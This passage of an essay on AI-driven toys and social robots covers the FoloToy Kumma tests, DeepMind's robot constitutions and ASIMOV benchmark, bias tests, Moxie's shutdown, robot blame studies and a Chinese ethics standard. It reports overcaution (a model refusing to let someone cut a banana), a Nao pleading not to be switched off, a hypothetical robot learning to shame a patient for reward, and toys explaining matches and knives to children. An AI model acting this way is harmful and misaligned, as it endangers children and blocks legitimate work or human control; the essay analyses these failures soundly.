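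Murray and colleagues were looking for failures rather than imitating typical children, so their results show that the bear could talk in this way but not how often a family would hear it. In a toy, the possibility alone is serious, just as a detachable sharp part on a doll is serious even if few children pull hard enough to remove it.

### The bear's return and the tests of 2026

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models the day after the PIRG report appeared. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, it then suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. AFP nevertheless found the bear on sale on the company's website, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. After FoloToy announced that it was restarting sales, Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models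 customers could choose, which suggested that OpenAI had already lifted its suspension. Since customers had a choice, AFP's and Futurism's accounts could both be correct.

Within a single month, November 2025, the same bear went from one learned controller to another, with different training and perhaps different moral limits. A parent who had read a review of the old controller would have learned little about the new one.

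FoloToy said it had added safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. PIRG retested the bear in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, as *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that rates media for families, advised against AI toys for children aged five and under and urged caution up to the age of 12. It objected both to the toys' bad answers and to emotional attachment, which it argued the toys create by design. In its poll, only 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% explicitly did not. Better filters would not address the objection about attachment, because a polite toy might keep a child from her friends more effectively than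 a rude one.

A PIRG report of March 2026 examined how language models meant for adults end up in toys. According to da Costa's summary, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the researchers built chatbots for teddy bears in 15 minutes, and the major model suppliers asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. OpenAI had said that its rules protecting minors applied to every developer using its models. But these rules are not part of the toy's controller, and in Kumma's case OpenAI enforced them only after outsiders had published transcripts.

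PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, in November 2026. The table combines results from Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

| Toy | What the testers reported |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and instructions for lighting a match |
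| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running and said where to find bleach, knives and batteries |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Mostly avoided mature topics but suggested where to find dangerous objects |
| Ropet Kamomo | Listened whenever it was on and took unexpected photographs, even in a mode meant to prevent them |
| Curio Grok | Listened whenever it was on |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
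| Miko 3 | Improved, and parents could now turn its chatbot off |

Kumma's improvement suggests that a company can correct much of this behaviour when it has a strong reason to. Alilo had also promised a review after PIRG's tests in 2025, but any changes it made did not last through a long conversation. Kumma's improvement also has limits. A Maryland PIRG associate told CBS News, in *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*, that all seven toys gave some information about where to find potentially dangerous objects. Such requests are hard to filter because "Where are the batteries?" is a harmless question from a ten-year-old with a dead torch but a dangerous one from a toddler who puts things in her mouth.

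More than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay that month to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon later told Denver7 that it had removed some products to review their claims (*Are AI toys safe for kids?*). In December, advocates urged American states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

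### Robot constitutions

A robot with arms can carry out actions that Kumma could only talk about. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to guide such robots with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that software puts before each request to a model. In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of programming Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a language model can now read these laws.

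Their own rules come mostly from a model as well. The process starts from ordinary pictures, because staging real accidents would be dangerous:

1. The researchers take a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing an everyday task in a home or office.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles text and images, suggests a change that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator then makes the change.
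3. Gemini invents several contexts for the picture and writes good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the dinner table.
4. Gemini writes rules to prevent the bad actions. One of them forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being.

This produces thousands of overlapping rules. A merging procedure adds a rule to the constitution only if it is new and does not conflict with the rest. Another procedure amends the rules. The model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, writes an exception, and looks for another such situation. For example, Asimov's first law would prevent a robot surgeon from making the cut that would save a patient, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm instead. After ten rounds, the rules tend to be general and wordy.

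Sermanet and colleagues describe this as a bottom-up approach because the rules come from cases. The robot then applies the rules top-down, as written principles. Ethicists judged the cases behind the Andersons' principle, whereas here a model generates the cases and drafts the rules. The researchers insist that people should review and edit a constitution before anyone uses it.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

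The same pictures, together with descriptions based on American hospital injury records, provide questions for the ASIMOV benchmark. A model is given a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen while the stove is on. It has to determine whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it is also given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The model's score, which the researchers call alignment, is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements. This score measures how well the model recognises bad instructions, not what a robot does.

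In a second, adversarial condition, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep strictly to any constitution it had. They wanted to show how much of the judgement came from the written rules. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
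| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines called "Good Person", after one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, after two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules based on pictures, after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average that includes the adversarial condition. In normal use, the model scored only 4.1 percentage points higher with the best-scoring constitution than with none, and still got about one question in eight wrong. A two-line constitution did slightly better than one with 128 rules. The adversarial comparison with no constitution is also unequal, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because a model told to reverse good and bad will naturally reverse its answer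 about what is undesirable.

Amendment did not always help. Five rounds raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds made Asimov's laws worse in both conditions. Apparently, an exception that fixes one imagined case can lead to wrong answers in others. The winning constitution is also nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. That is far too long for a care-home manager to check, although the main argument for written rules is that people can read and change them.

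Sermanet and colleagues also tried a constitution in live video calls. The model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. But it refused to let someone cut a banana because another rule protected fragile items, and it objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. The researchers regard the refusal over the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people differ.

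In another test, the model checked commands from a driving system that an attacker had tricked. With several of the constitutions, the model caught the dangerous command in all seven situations, but it also did so without a constitution when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and warned it about such tricks. The researchers propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command, much like the ethical layer on the Bristol robots, but they have not built it.

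Google DeepMind released a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025 and described it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* The new version adds generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and tests whether a model recognises the risk and when it would intervene. It also tests whether models respect a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much it can lift. These tests are closer to a robot's work than yes-or-no questions about still pictures, but the model still answers questions instead of physically intervening.

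### What a majority vote can miss

ASIMOV counts agreement with people as success, so it is a poor test for prejudices that most people share. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), by Andrew Hundt and colleagues, tests for prejudice directly. The researchers gave language models tasks that a robot might face, such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how close to stand to someone or assigning work, and varied the description of the person. The models treated people differently according to disability, religion, nationality and other characteristics. For example, they labelled mute people untrustworthy but did not label able-bodied people that way.

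Hundt and colleagues also asked models to rate whether harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. All the models they tested failed, and each approved a request to take away someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. When a request describes taking a cane as moving an object, a model may not connect it with injury, even though the person cannot walk without the cane.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well refuse the same requests. The results still show why a single accuracy score is not enough. A model could match most people's judgements about stoves and knives and still make its robot stand further away from disabled residents. One encounter would not reveal this, because standing two metres from a person is not wrong in itself. An inspector would have to compare how the robot treated many people, which a filter that checks one action at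 a time cannot do.

### A rule that a model reads and a rule that a program executes

Suppose engineers replaced the volume rule that the Parkinson's mediator robot uses to detect yelling with a language model given the instruction "Step in if the patient is being treated without respect". The robot could then respond to a caregiver who sneers quietly, which the volume rule would miss. The engineers would not have to list every kind of disrespect, because the model has learned from a great deal of text what people mean by the word.

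This flexibility would make the behaviour harder for the engineers to predict. A program applies the volume rule identically at every visit, and if the rule goes wrong, they can find the threshold and change it. The sentence has no threshold to change, and its effect depends on the model, the other rules and what people have just said in the room. The effect may also change when the supplier updates the model. Engineers can delete a sentence from a constitution, but the behaviour may continue because the model also learned it in training.

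ASIMOV's adversarial condition roughly measures how much a constitution relies on the model's own views about good and bad. Telling the model to reverse good and bad lowered the score by 27.5 points with the two-line constitution and by 6.8 with the 128-rule one. A program executing a rule such as "Do not leave the fenced area" would have lost no points, because it has no such views to reverse. Specific rules make a language model behave somewhat more like a program, but they also have the same weakness: people must foresee what to specify.

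It is also harder to prove that a language model will follow its rules. Dennis and colleagues could use model checking on the consequence engine because it had few states and exact rules, but engineers can only test a rule about respect by trying more conversations. Designers could sensibly have the program enforce the limits they can state exactly, such as maximum force, a closed door or a microphone that is off unless the child presses a button, and leave tone and tact to the model. Even exact limits work only if the company implements them, as shown by the photographs that Ropet Kamomo took in its restricted mode. Kumma's bad conversations fall between the two categories, since "no sexual content for children" is easy to state but violations take judgement to recognise. A second model that checks each reply might help, although it could make the same mistakes as the first.

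### When the company switches the robot off

Moxie, a small robot made by the Californian company Embodied, harmed children because its maker closed, not because of anything it said. Embodied sold it for about $800 as a companion that would help children aged roughly five to ten practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024, the company announced that it was closing because a funding round had failed. Moxie needed remote servers to hold a conversation, so Embodied warned families that the robots would soon stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, some of whom cried about losing a friend.

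Testing Moxie's replies would not have revealed this risk. A constitution for the robot's conduct would not have helped either, because Moxie depended on servers that Embodied had to pay for. The harm came from Embodied's finances and from its decision to sell a robot that people would become attached to when it could not promise to keep the robot running. People can ask who is responsible for that without deciding whether a learning machine creates a responsibility gap.

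The control architecture determined how the closure affected a child. Paro's behaviour runs on a computer inside the seal, so it can keep working after its manufacturer closes, until a part breaks. Moxie kept its face and motors but lost the system that generated what it said. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers, which showed that a design less dependent on the company was possible. If Embodied had prepared that option before selling the first robot, families could have kept Moxie running without waiting for a fix.

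Remote control can also protect children. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access within a day because Kumma's replies came from OpenAI's servers, and FoloToy could change the bear's safeguards without collecting every toy. If all the software had been inside the bear, the version that talked about sex might still be in hundreds of bedrooms. A manufacturer could keep the ability to withdraw a dangerous model and still give owners a simpler offline backup, perhaps with a few hundred written lines like Hello Barbie's. The robot could then say goodbye to a child, though she would probably still be upset that it had become duller overnight.

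## Who is blamed, and who is responsible, when a robot wrongs someone

Families who lost Moxie knew which company had let them down, but when a robot insults or cheats someone, people may blame the robot, its maker, whoever deployed it, or nobody. Psychologists have studied whom people blame in these cases, and philosophers have debated who deserves the blame.

### Robovie and the $20 prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot from the Japanese research institute ATR, cheat 40 undergraduates, one at a time. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) contains the script. Over about 15 minutes, Robovie shook the student's hand, showed them a bonsai tree and admired their shoes. It also contradicted an experimenter about where the tree came from, and the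 experimenter admitted that Robovie was right.

Robovie then ran a scavenger hunt. A student who spotted at least seven of the 20 items on a card within two minutes would win $20. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five. The experimenter had left the room, so the student had to argue with the robot.

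Robovie's replies to objections were also scripted. It told students that it never made mistakes like that and that they had seemed nervous. If a student held up the card with the items crossed off, it insisted that the student must be wrong. If a student asked which items it had counted, it replied that it had only kept track of the number. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

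In a 50-minute interview afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 7 how responsible and how accountable Robovie was. They also rated a person who had done the same thing and a vending machine that had failed to give the right change. Twenty-six of the 40 students (65%) attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. They held it less accountable than the person and more accountable than the vending machine. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for this percentage is wide, from about 50% to 78%.

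Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that half of the students thought Robovie was conscious and about 30% thought it had emotions. At least a third of the students must therefore have held it accountable without believing it had emotions.

A hidden person operated Robovie throughout, and the researchers had written the denial it delivered. One student nevertheless argued that Robovie had freely chosen to withhold the prize: "It wasn't like someone told him to do that." The interviewer told the students about the operator, but only after the ratings, according to the order of questions in the coding manual. The ratings therefore show how people judge a robot that seems to act by itself and, like the reactions to the Nao that pleaded to stay on, provide no information about the controller.

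The script may also have raised the ratings. If a student asked for the experimenter, Robovie replied, "I'm the one responsible." Students who heard this then rated how responsible the robot was. A second version of Robovie that referred complaints to the researchers would have shown how much difference the claim made.

Some students also seem to have meant less by "accountable" than a philosopher would. One thought the vending machine was not responsible for a malfunction but was accountable, because giving the right change was its purpose. Others partly blamed themselves, since they might not have called out their answers loudly enough. The scales did not cover the people who had built or operated Robovie, so the experiment cannot show whether blaming a robot reduces the blame placed on them.

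### Experiments that varied the machine's autonomy

In *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness to a Humanoid Social Robot* (2014), Heather Gary, a member of the Robovie team, tested whether it matters where people think the robot's behaviour comes from. Eighty adults watched a video of Robovie working with someone on a creative task. Gary told half of them that Robovie generated its own behaviour and the other half that a person controlled it remotely. The first group attributed more agency to the robot, and people who attributed more agency to it gave it more credit for the work. She did not measure blame, which people may assign differently.

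People's beliefs about what controls a robot also affect how responsible they think it is. In an experiment with a robot that gave people good or bad feedback on a quiz, participants held it more responsible if they believed it had generated the feedback than if they believed programmers had written it. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, as summarised in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, argue that people are more likely to hold a machine morally responsible if it appears to have certain capacities, including the ability to act without human input.

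Most experiments that also measure blame for makers or users concern machines other than social robots. Li and colleagues (2016) found that when a car was autonomous, blame increased most for its manufacturer and the government. People also blamed the autonomous car more than an ordinary one, though less than they blamed an ordinary car's driver. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart described an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Their results suggest that the more sophisticated the system is, the more blame people shift from its user to the system.

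People can hold a machine partly responsible even when it is not very autonomous. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research by Louis Longin and colleagues on drivers helped by an AI assistant. Participants thought of the assistant as a tool but still held it partly responsible for what happened, which they did not do for an instrument without AI.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports two studies in which people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, whether the agent was human or machine. In a third study, the more people blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. That result matters most for social robots, because several agents could usually be blamed for a hurtful remark.

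People can also think that a machine caused a harm without blaming it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that measured these judgements separately. Participants considered a person who gave an AI system a harmless goal, which the system then pursued by illegal means. The researchers varied how much agency the system had and asked about causality, blame and foreseeability. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment about a robot that humiliates someone, in which participants rate the robot, its maker and the care home separately.

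### Why blaming the robot may be a mistake

The philosopher Kneer notes that people blame robots even though philosophers consider this absurd. Blaming someone partly means demanding an answer, such as an excuse or an apology. Robovie could not answer for the denial, and the people who could were in other rooms. The robot had no reasons of its own, and any apology it spoke would have come from its hidden operator.

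Kneer worries that blame may move from owners, users and designers to the machine, which would make those people less accountable. Time concluded more bluntly from the Robovie study that if robots are to blame, essentially nobody is. The pattern Meier and colleagues found supports Kneer's worry. If a family blames a robot's maker less because the robot seems to have decided for itself, the maker benefits from an impression it can easily create. A company could have its robot announce "I decided" or, like Robovie, claim responsibility outright. It would be more honest for the robot to name someone who can deal with a complaint.

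There is a case for sometimes treating a machine as responsible. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino describe a pragmatic approach that treats responsibility as a means of regulating behaviour in society. Scolding a robot then makes sense if it makes the robot behave better. But this works only with a robot that learns from its user, not one with a fixed script, and even then the scolding is closer to training than to blame.

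Alaieri and Vellino go further, suggesting that when a robot learns its rules from experience, the machine bears more of the responsibility. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, where malicious users coaxed it into making racist remarks. Many people thought the remarks were Tay's fault, but Alaieri and Vellino consider Tay blameless because it never intended to offend anyone. Their two claims are consistent only if "responsibility" means something weaker than blame. Tay produced the remarks, but only the users who provoked them and Microsoft, which gave strangers a machine that learned from whatever they told it, could have been expected to know better.

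### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even if blaming a robot is a mistake, it does not follow that some person deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias, who later criticised Arkin's governor, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody does. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. This requires them to know how it will behave and to be able to make it behave differently.
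2. What a learning machine does depends on its experience in use as well as on its original program.
3. Its maker and operator therefore cannot fully predict or control what it does.
4. They are therefore not responsible for what it does as a result of its learning.
5. If the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is.

For a person *x* and a harm *h*, the first step is

R(*x*, *h*) ⇒ C(*x*, *h*) ∧ F(*x*, *h*),

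where R is responsibility, C is control and F is foresight. If no person has both control and foresight, no person is responsible. The logic is sound, so critics have to dispute how much control and foresight responsibility requires.

Matthias had technical reasons for the second and third steps. A neural network has no faulty line of code for an engineer to find. A machine that uses reinforcement learning may keep trying things out while people use it, so some of its mistakes are part of how it learns. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

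Misselhorn draws the milder conclusion from similar facts that it makes sense to call a system like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, an agent, because its programmers cannot anticipate its every move. Her claim concerns how to describe the machine and doesn't settle what its makers should have done before releasing it.

### Replies to Matthias

Releasing an unpredictable machine is a choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a company that cannot control what its robot will learn still decides whether to sell it, to whom and with what limits.

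This reply makes the company responsible for taking a risk, but the risk may have been reasonable. Doctors prescribe drugs that harm a few patients, and often nobody deserves blame. Matthias could answer that the responsibility gap remains for the particular harm. However, a lack of blame is troubling only if someone did wrong. If everyone took proper care, the harm may have been an accident, though the injured person may still deserve help.

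Critics also deny that responsibility requires foresight of the exact event. A person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground need not know which child will pick it up. Numbers make the same point about robots. Suppose a company has 200 robots in care homes, each robot has ten conversations a day, and one conversation in 10,000 humiliates somebody. In 30 days there will be 60,000 conversations and, on average, six humiliations. The chance of at least one is

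1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998.

The company cannot know who will be harmed or what the robot will say, but it can be almost certain that this kind of harm will happen within the month, so not knowing the details is a poor excuse for having no way to detect or stop it. This argument is weaker for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to imagine.

Responsibility can also belong to several people. Alaieri and Vellino cite Deborah Johnson's argument that no one person can be responsible for the actions of autonomous agents, because nobody can fully predict them. Her argument does not rule out a group being responsible. Alaieri and Vellino also describe the view that the manufacturer and the user, among others, may share responsibility. Kumma's conversations, for instance, depended on the supplier of the model, on FoloToy and on whoever chose the model in the settings.

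When people share responsibility for a robot's conduct, they may blame one another. "The Rules", a set of principles from the Ad Hoc Committee on Responsible Computing, tries to prevent this with the principle that one party's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. A designer, for example, is no less responsible because a care home was also careless. Participants in Meier and colleagues' third study, however, blamed one agent less when they blamed the other more. Anyone who investigates a robot's conduct should therefore judge each party's choices separately before comparing them.

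Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci object that Matthias combined several problems. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they distinguish these gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain to those affected what they did with the machine and why.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when officials cannot give such an explanation to the public.
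- An *active responsibility gap* exists when people do not know, or cannot fulfil, their duty to prevent harm.

A robot's behaviour can go unexplained even when someone is to blame for it. The manager of a care home, for example, may deserve blame for buying an untested robot and still be unable to tell a patient why it insulted him. Machine learning is only one cause of such gaps in responsibility. A badly organised hospital can also leave nurses unsure who should check a robot that follows a simple script. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to keep the whole arrangement of people and machines responsive to human reasons. They also argue that at least one person should understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

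This is more useful to a care home than Matthias's choice between giving up the machines and facing a responsibility gap, because a manager can act on each of the four. But it doesn't refute his argument about culpability, which was his main concern.

### One humiliation, three controllers

Arthur, a hypothetical patient, is recovering from a stroke and sometimes wets himself. A robot in his room reminds him to use the toilet. One afternoon, while his grandson and two neighbours are visiting, it announces, "Arthur, you've wet yourself again." He hears the same words whichever of the following controllers produced them.

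With a *written script*, a moisture sensor in his chair triggers the sentence. The programmers wrote no condition about visitors.

The developers of the *model trained beforehand* used recordings of nurses and patients to train it, then froze it. The nurses in the recordings spoke plainly about such matters, but they were nearly always alone with the patient.

With a *model that keeps learning*, the robot starts with polite reminders and counts a success when Arthur goes to the toilet within five minutes. He responds to three in ten private reminders, but to eight in ten given in front of visitors, when shame makes him hurry off. With a learning rule like the one described for Paro, the values of the two kinds of reminder settle at about 0.3 and 0.8. The robot learns to save its reminders for visiting hours, and then to use blunter words because they get him moving faster.

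| Controller | What the developer could have known and changed | What the care home could have known and changed | What Arthur could have known and changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written script | Could read the sentence and see that the rule ignored visitors; could send the nurse a silent message instead | Could hear the sentence in a demonstration; could turn off spoken alerts if the robot had that setting | Could learn of the problem only when it happened; could ask staff to remove the robot |
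| Trained beforehand | Could not foresee the exact sentence, but knew that the recordings contained few visitors; could test the robot with visitors or retrain it | Could ask where the developer had tested it; could switch it off during visits | Could complain, but this would not change the model unless the developer heard about it |
| Keeps learning from Arthur | Could not foresee what he would teach it, but knew that it rewarded speed alone; could change the reward, keep a log and provide a reset | Could notice over several weeks that it was becoming blunter; could reset it if the developer had made this possible | Could not know that hurrying encouraged it, unless somebody told him |

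The developer of the script has the least excuse, because anyone who read the rule and imagined a visitor would have seen the problem. The care home also has some responsibility if it heard the sentence beforehand and left the alert on.

The developer of the frozen model failed when it used recordings with very few visitors to prepare the robot for rooms with visitors, even though nobody wrote or predicted the sentence the robot later said. If the developer warned the home about this gap and the home still left the robot on during visits, the home carries much more of the responsibility.

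The learning robot looks most like Matthias's case, because the behaviour developed after delivery and only with Arthur. But the developer did not need to predict how Arthur in particular would react. Shame makes many people move quickly, and a controller that rewards only speed will learn whatever behaviour produces it. If the developer had subtracted 0.6 for every public reminder, the value of public reminders would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, and the robot would have preferred private ones, valued at 0.3.

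If the controller keeps learning after delivery, somebody at the home also has to keep watching it, whereas most of the important checks on a frozen controller can happen before Arthur meets the robot. A nurse can do this only if she knows it is her job, has the time, and can see what has changed. If the developer provided no log and no reset, it would be unfair to blame her for not intervening. Arthur helped to cause the behaviour, but he is not responsible for it, because he had no reason to think that his trips to the toilet were teaching the robot to shame him.

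A small culpability gap may still remain. Suppose the developer penalised the robot for giving reminders in public, the nurses checked the log every week, and the robot learned to play a certain tune before each private reminder. Arthur's grandson works out what the tune means and laughs when he hears it from the corridor. It would be harsh to blame anybody for not foreseeing that. Arthur is still owed an explanation and a different tune, and the home and the developer can provide both without admitting guilt. If they keep the tune after learning of the problem, they would be to blame the next time someone laughs.

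Arthur may not assign blame this way. The experiments suggest that he would blame the robot more if he thought it had come up with the remark itself, although the words hurt him equally in all three cases. Whether he can claim compensation is a separate matter of product liability.

### Predictability as a condition of trust

Alaieri and Vellino argue that people need to know which ethical principles an autonomous robot applies, and that it applies them deterministically and predictably, before they can trust it. They also expect trust to grow through repeated good experiences. They add that a person cannot assess a decision without an explanation. A robot might correctly work out the best action in a complicated emergency and still look unethical to someone who couldn't follow the calculation. People can understand a reason based on rules, whereas even AlphaGo's developers had difficulty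 explaining its errors and brilliant moves.

The argument supports Arthur's scripted robot in one respect, because a nurse who has read the rule knows what the robot will do when the chair gets wet. But that knowledge is a reason to keep the robot away from Arthur's visitors. Predictability helps people decide when to trust a machine, and they may decide never to trust it.

Determinism is also different from predictability. A frozen network can give the same output for the same input without anyone knowing what principle, if any, it follows. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote exact rules for their Nao, and it still surprised them by going to the wrong person. People trust nurses without being able to predict exactly what they will say. Arthur trusts a good nurse because he is confident she won't mention his wet trousers in front of his grandson, and that if she did, she would be sorry and could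 tell him how it happened.

It is more realistic to require a robot to keep a few important commitments while the rest of its behaviour varies. The developer could program the robot to block every spoken toilet reminder when the camera detects a second person, whatever the learned model outputs. Arthur could understand that commitment, and the nurses could test it. They would also need to know how often the camera misses someone, such as a child sitting behind the bed.

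Repeated good experience with a robot is weaker evidence of how it will behave if it keeps learning. After thirty pleasant days in June, the nurses know something about the controller Arthur's robot had then, but it may have changed by August. The home could let the robot learn only during supervised periods and freeze its controller in between, so that the nurses' observations would still apply when they left it with Arthur.

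## China's proposed off switch for robot emotions

The developer of Arthur's robot could have programmed it never to mention the toilet in front of visitors, but no law in the example required this. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants to take some such choices away from makers of humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, it announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the robots' ethical design. Among other things, the standard would require a one-touch control that turns off a robot's emotional mode.

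According to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026), the ministry published a proposal to start work on a standard, not a finished text or a rule in force. It invited comments from 3 to 9 December. El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides* reports that the drafters would have 18 months to write this standard and eight others, on matters such as electrical and mechanical safety.

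The state news agency Xinhua summarised the plan in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The data requirements would make robots encrypt biometric records, protect privacy automatically in intimate settings and carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The requirements about how robots treat people are harder to turn into software, and Xinhua's summary does not define "emotional mode", "intimate" or "excessive".

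### Saying what it is and asking before it touches

Press reports differ on how often a robot would have to identify itself. El Comercio mentions only when someone switches it on. Eastern Eye (2026) adds periodic reminders, while Global Times (2026) reports that the robot would have to do so for as long as it is on. Xinhua's Chinese wording, 开机持续提示, supports the Global Times version because 持续 means "continuously". The wording doesn't specify whether a badge or a light would be enough or whether the robot would have to speak.

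A badge needs no controller. A spoken reminder is also easy to program, but one every ten minutes would mean 72 in a twelve-hour day, and some could interrupt a resident talking about her dead husband. To choose a better moment, the robot would have to judge the conversation. Reminding people that they are talking to a robot also does more to prevent deception than dependence. The students who heard the Nao beg not to be switched off could see that it was a robot, and some still felt sorry for it.

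The second requirement is that the user actively confirm any intimate physical contact. Some reports, including one by TRT Haber, extend this to all physical contact, but Xinhua's summary does not. Engineers could build the confirmation into the control layers of a typical humanoid. *来，看看机器人的“类人生活”（瞰前沿）* (张, 徐 and 张, 2025) describes a "brain" that handles language and plans tasks and a "cerebellum" that controls the joints. A simple program between the two could block the robot from moving its hands to a person's body until that person pressed a button or said yes.

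That program would not distinguish intimate contact from other contact. A robot may make the same movement to steady a woman by the hand on the stairs as to hold her hand on the sofa. If it asked permission before every contact, it might ask forty times while washing and dressing her, and it would be too late to catch her if she fell. An exception for falls would help, but the robot would have to recognise a fall. In the 2025 article, one contributor expects service robots to ask permission before they enter a bedroom, which is an easier rule to program because a doorway has a fixed position.

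A person with advanced dementia may be unable to confirm anything, or may say yes to every question. The researchers who worked with Paro and Lovot in Canadian care homes watched throughout each session for signs such as turning away. A robot that touches people would need to do the same and stop when someone pulled back, even if that person had just said yes.

### What the switch would turn off

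Some robots keep emotion in identifiable variables, so an engineer could find the part to switch off. The engineer could hold Paro's internal levels at neutral, or make a robot running EEGS ignore the emotion that the software selects.

Newer designs may have no separate emotional component to disconnect. In People's Daily's *人形机器人能否走进千家万户*, the law professor Zhang Linghan describes end-to-end models, in which one model replaces the chain of separate modules between a robot's sensors and its movements. If one model also produced all of the robot's speech, the same calculation would produce both the words and the warmth of a question such as "Did your hip keep you awake again?"

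Engineers could still provide a switch, but they would have to decide what it did. It could turn off the face motors, flatten the voice and block hugs. These functions are fixed and easy to test, but they wouldn't prevent the robot from saying "I missed you."

The switch could also add an instruction to the model, such as "Do not claim to have feelings." Like the instructions in a talking toy, this would make such claims less likely but would not rule them out. If affectionate remarks fell from 20% of replies to 1%, a robot that gave 300 replies a day would still make three a day instead of 60. The instruction would also be less effective if the conversation contained months of endearments. The software could withhold the endearments from the model, but it would need to keep the resident's allergies and her daughter's name.

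A third possibility is for the switch to hand control to a different controller, such as a set of pre-written lines like Hello Barbie's. The switch would then work reliably, but the robot would lose most of its conversation. The standard would be easier to enforce if it listed the behaviours that must stop, such as claims to love or miss the user and displays of sadness when she leaves. Inspectors could then test any robot, whether or not it had a component called an emotional mode.

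The switch should turn off a robot's expression of emotion but not its recognition of emotion, because the robot still needs to notice when a resident is crying or in pain. Scheutz warned that a flat manner is not neutral, and a resident might conclude that the robot is angry with her. The robot could explain in one sentence that someone had turned the mode off.

The switch should also bypass the language model. Otherwise the robot might plead with a user who reaches for the button, as the Nao did, and change the user's mind. But even a perfect switch works only if someone uses it, and a person who has become dependent on the robot's affection may be the least willing to turn it off.

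### Dependence and the goals of training

The plan would also limit excessive emotional companionship and forbid robots from inducing emotional dependence. A filter could block the worst sentences, such as Miko 3's remark that it would feel very sad if a tester left. However, a robot may create dependence without saying anything objectionable, by being patient and available at any hour.

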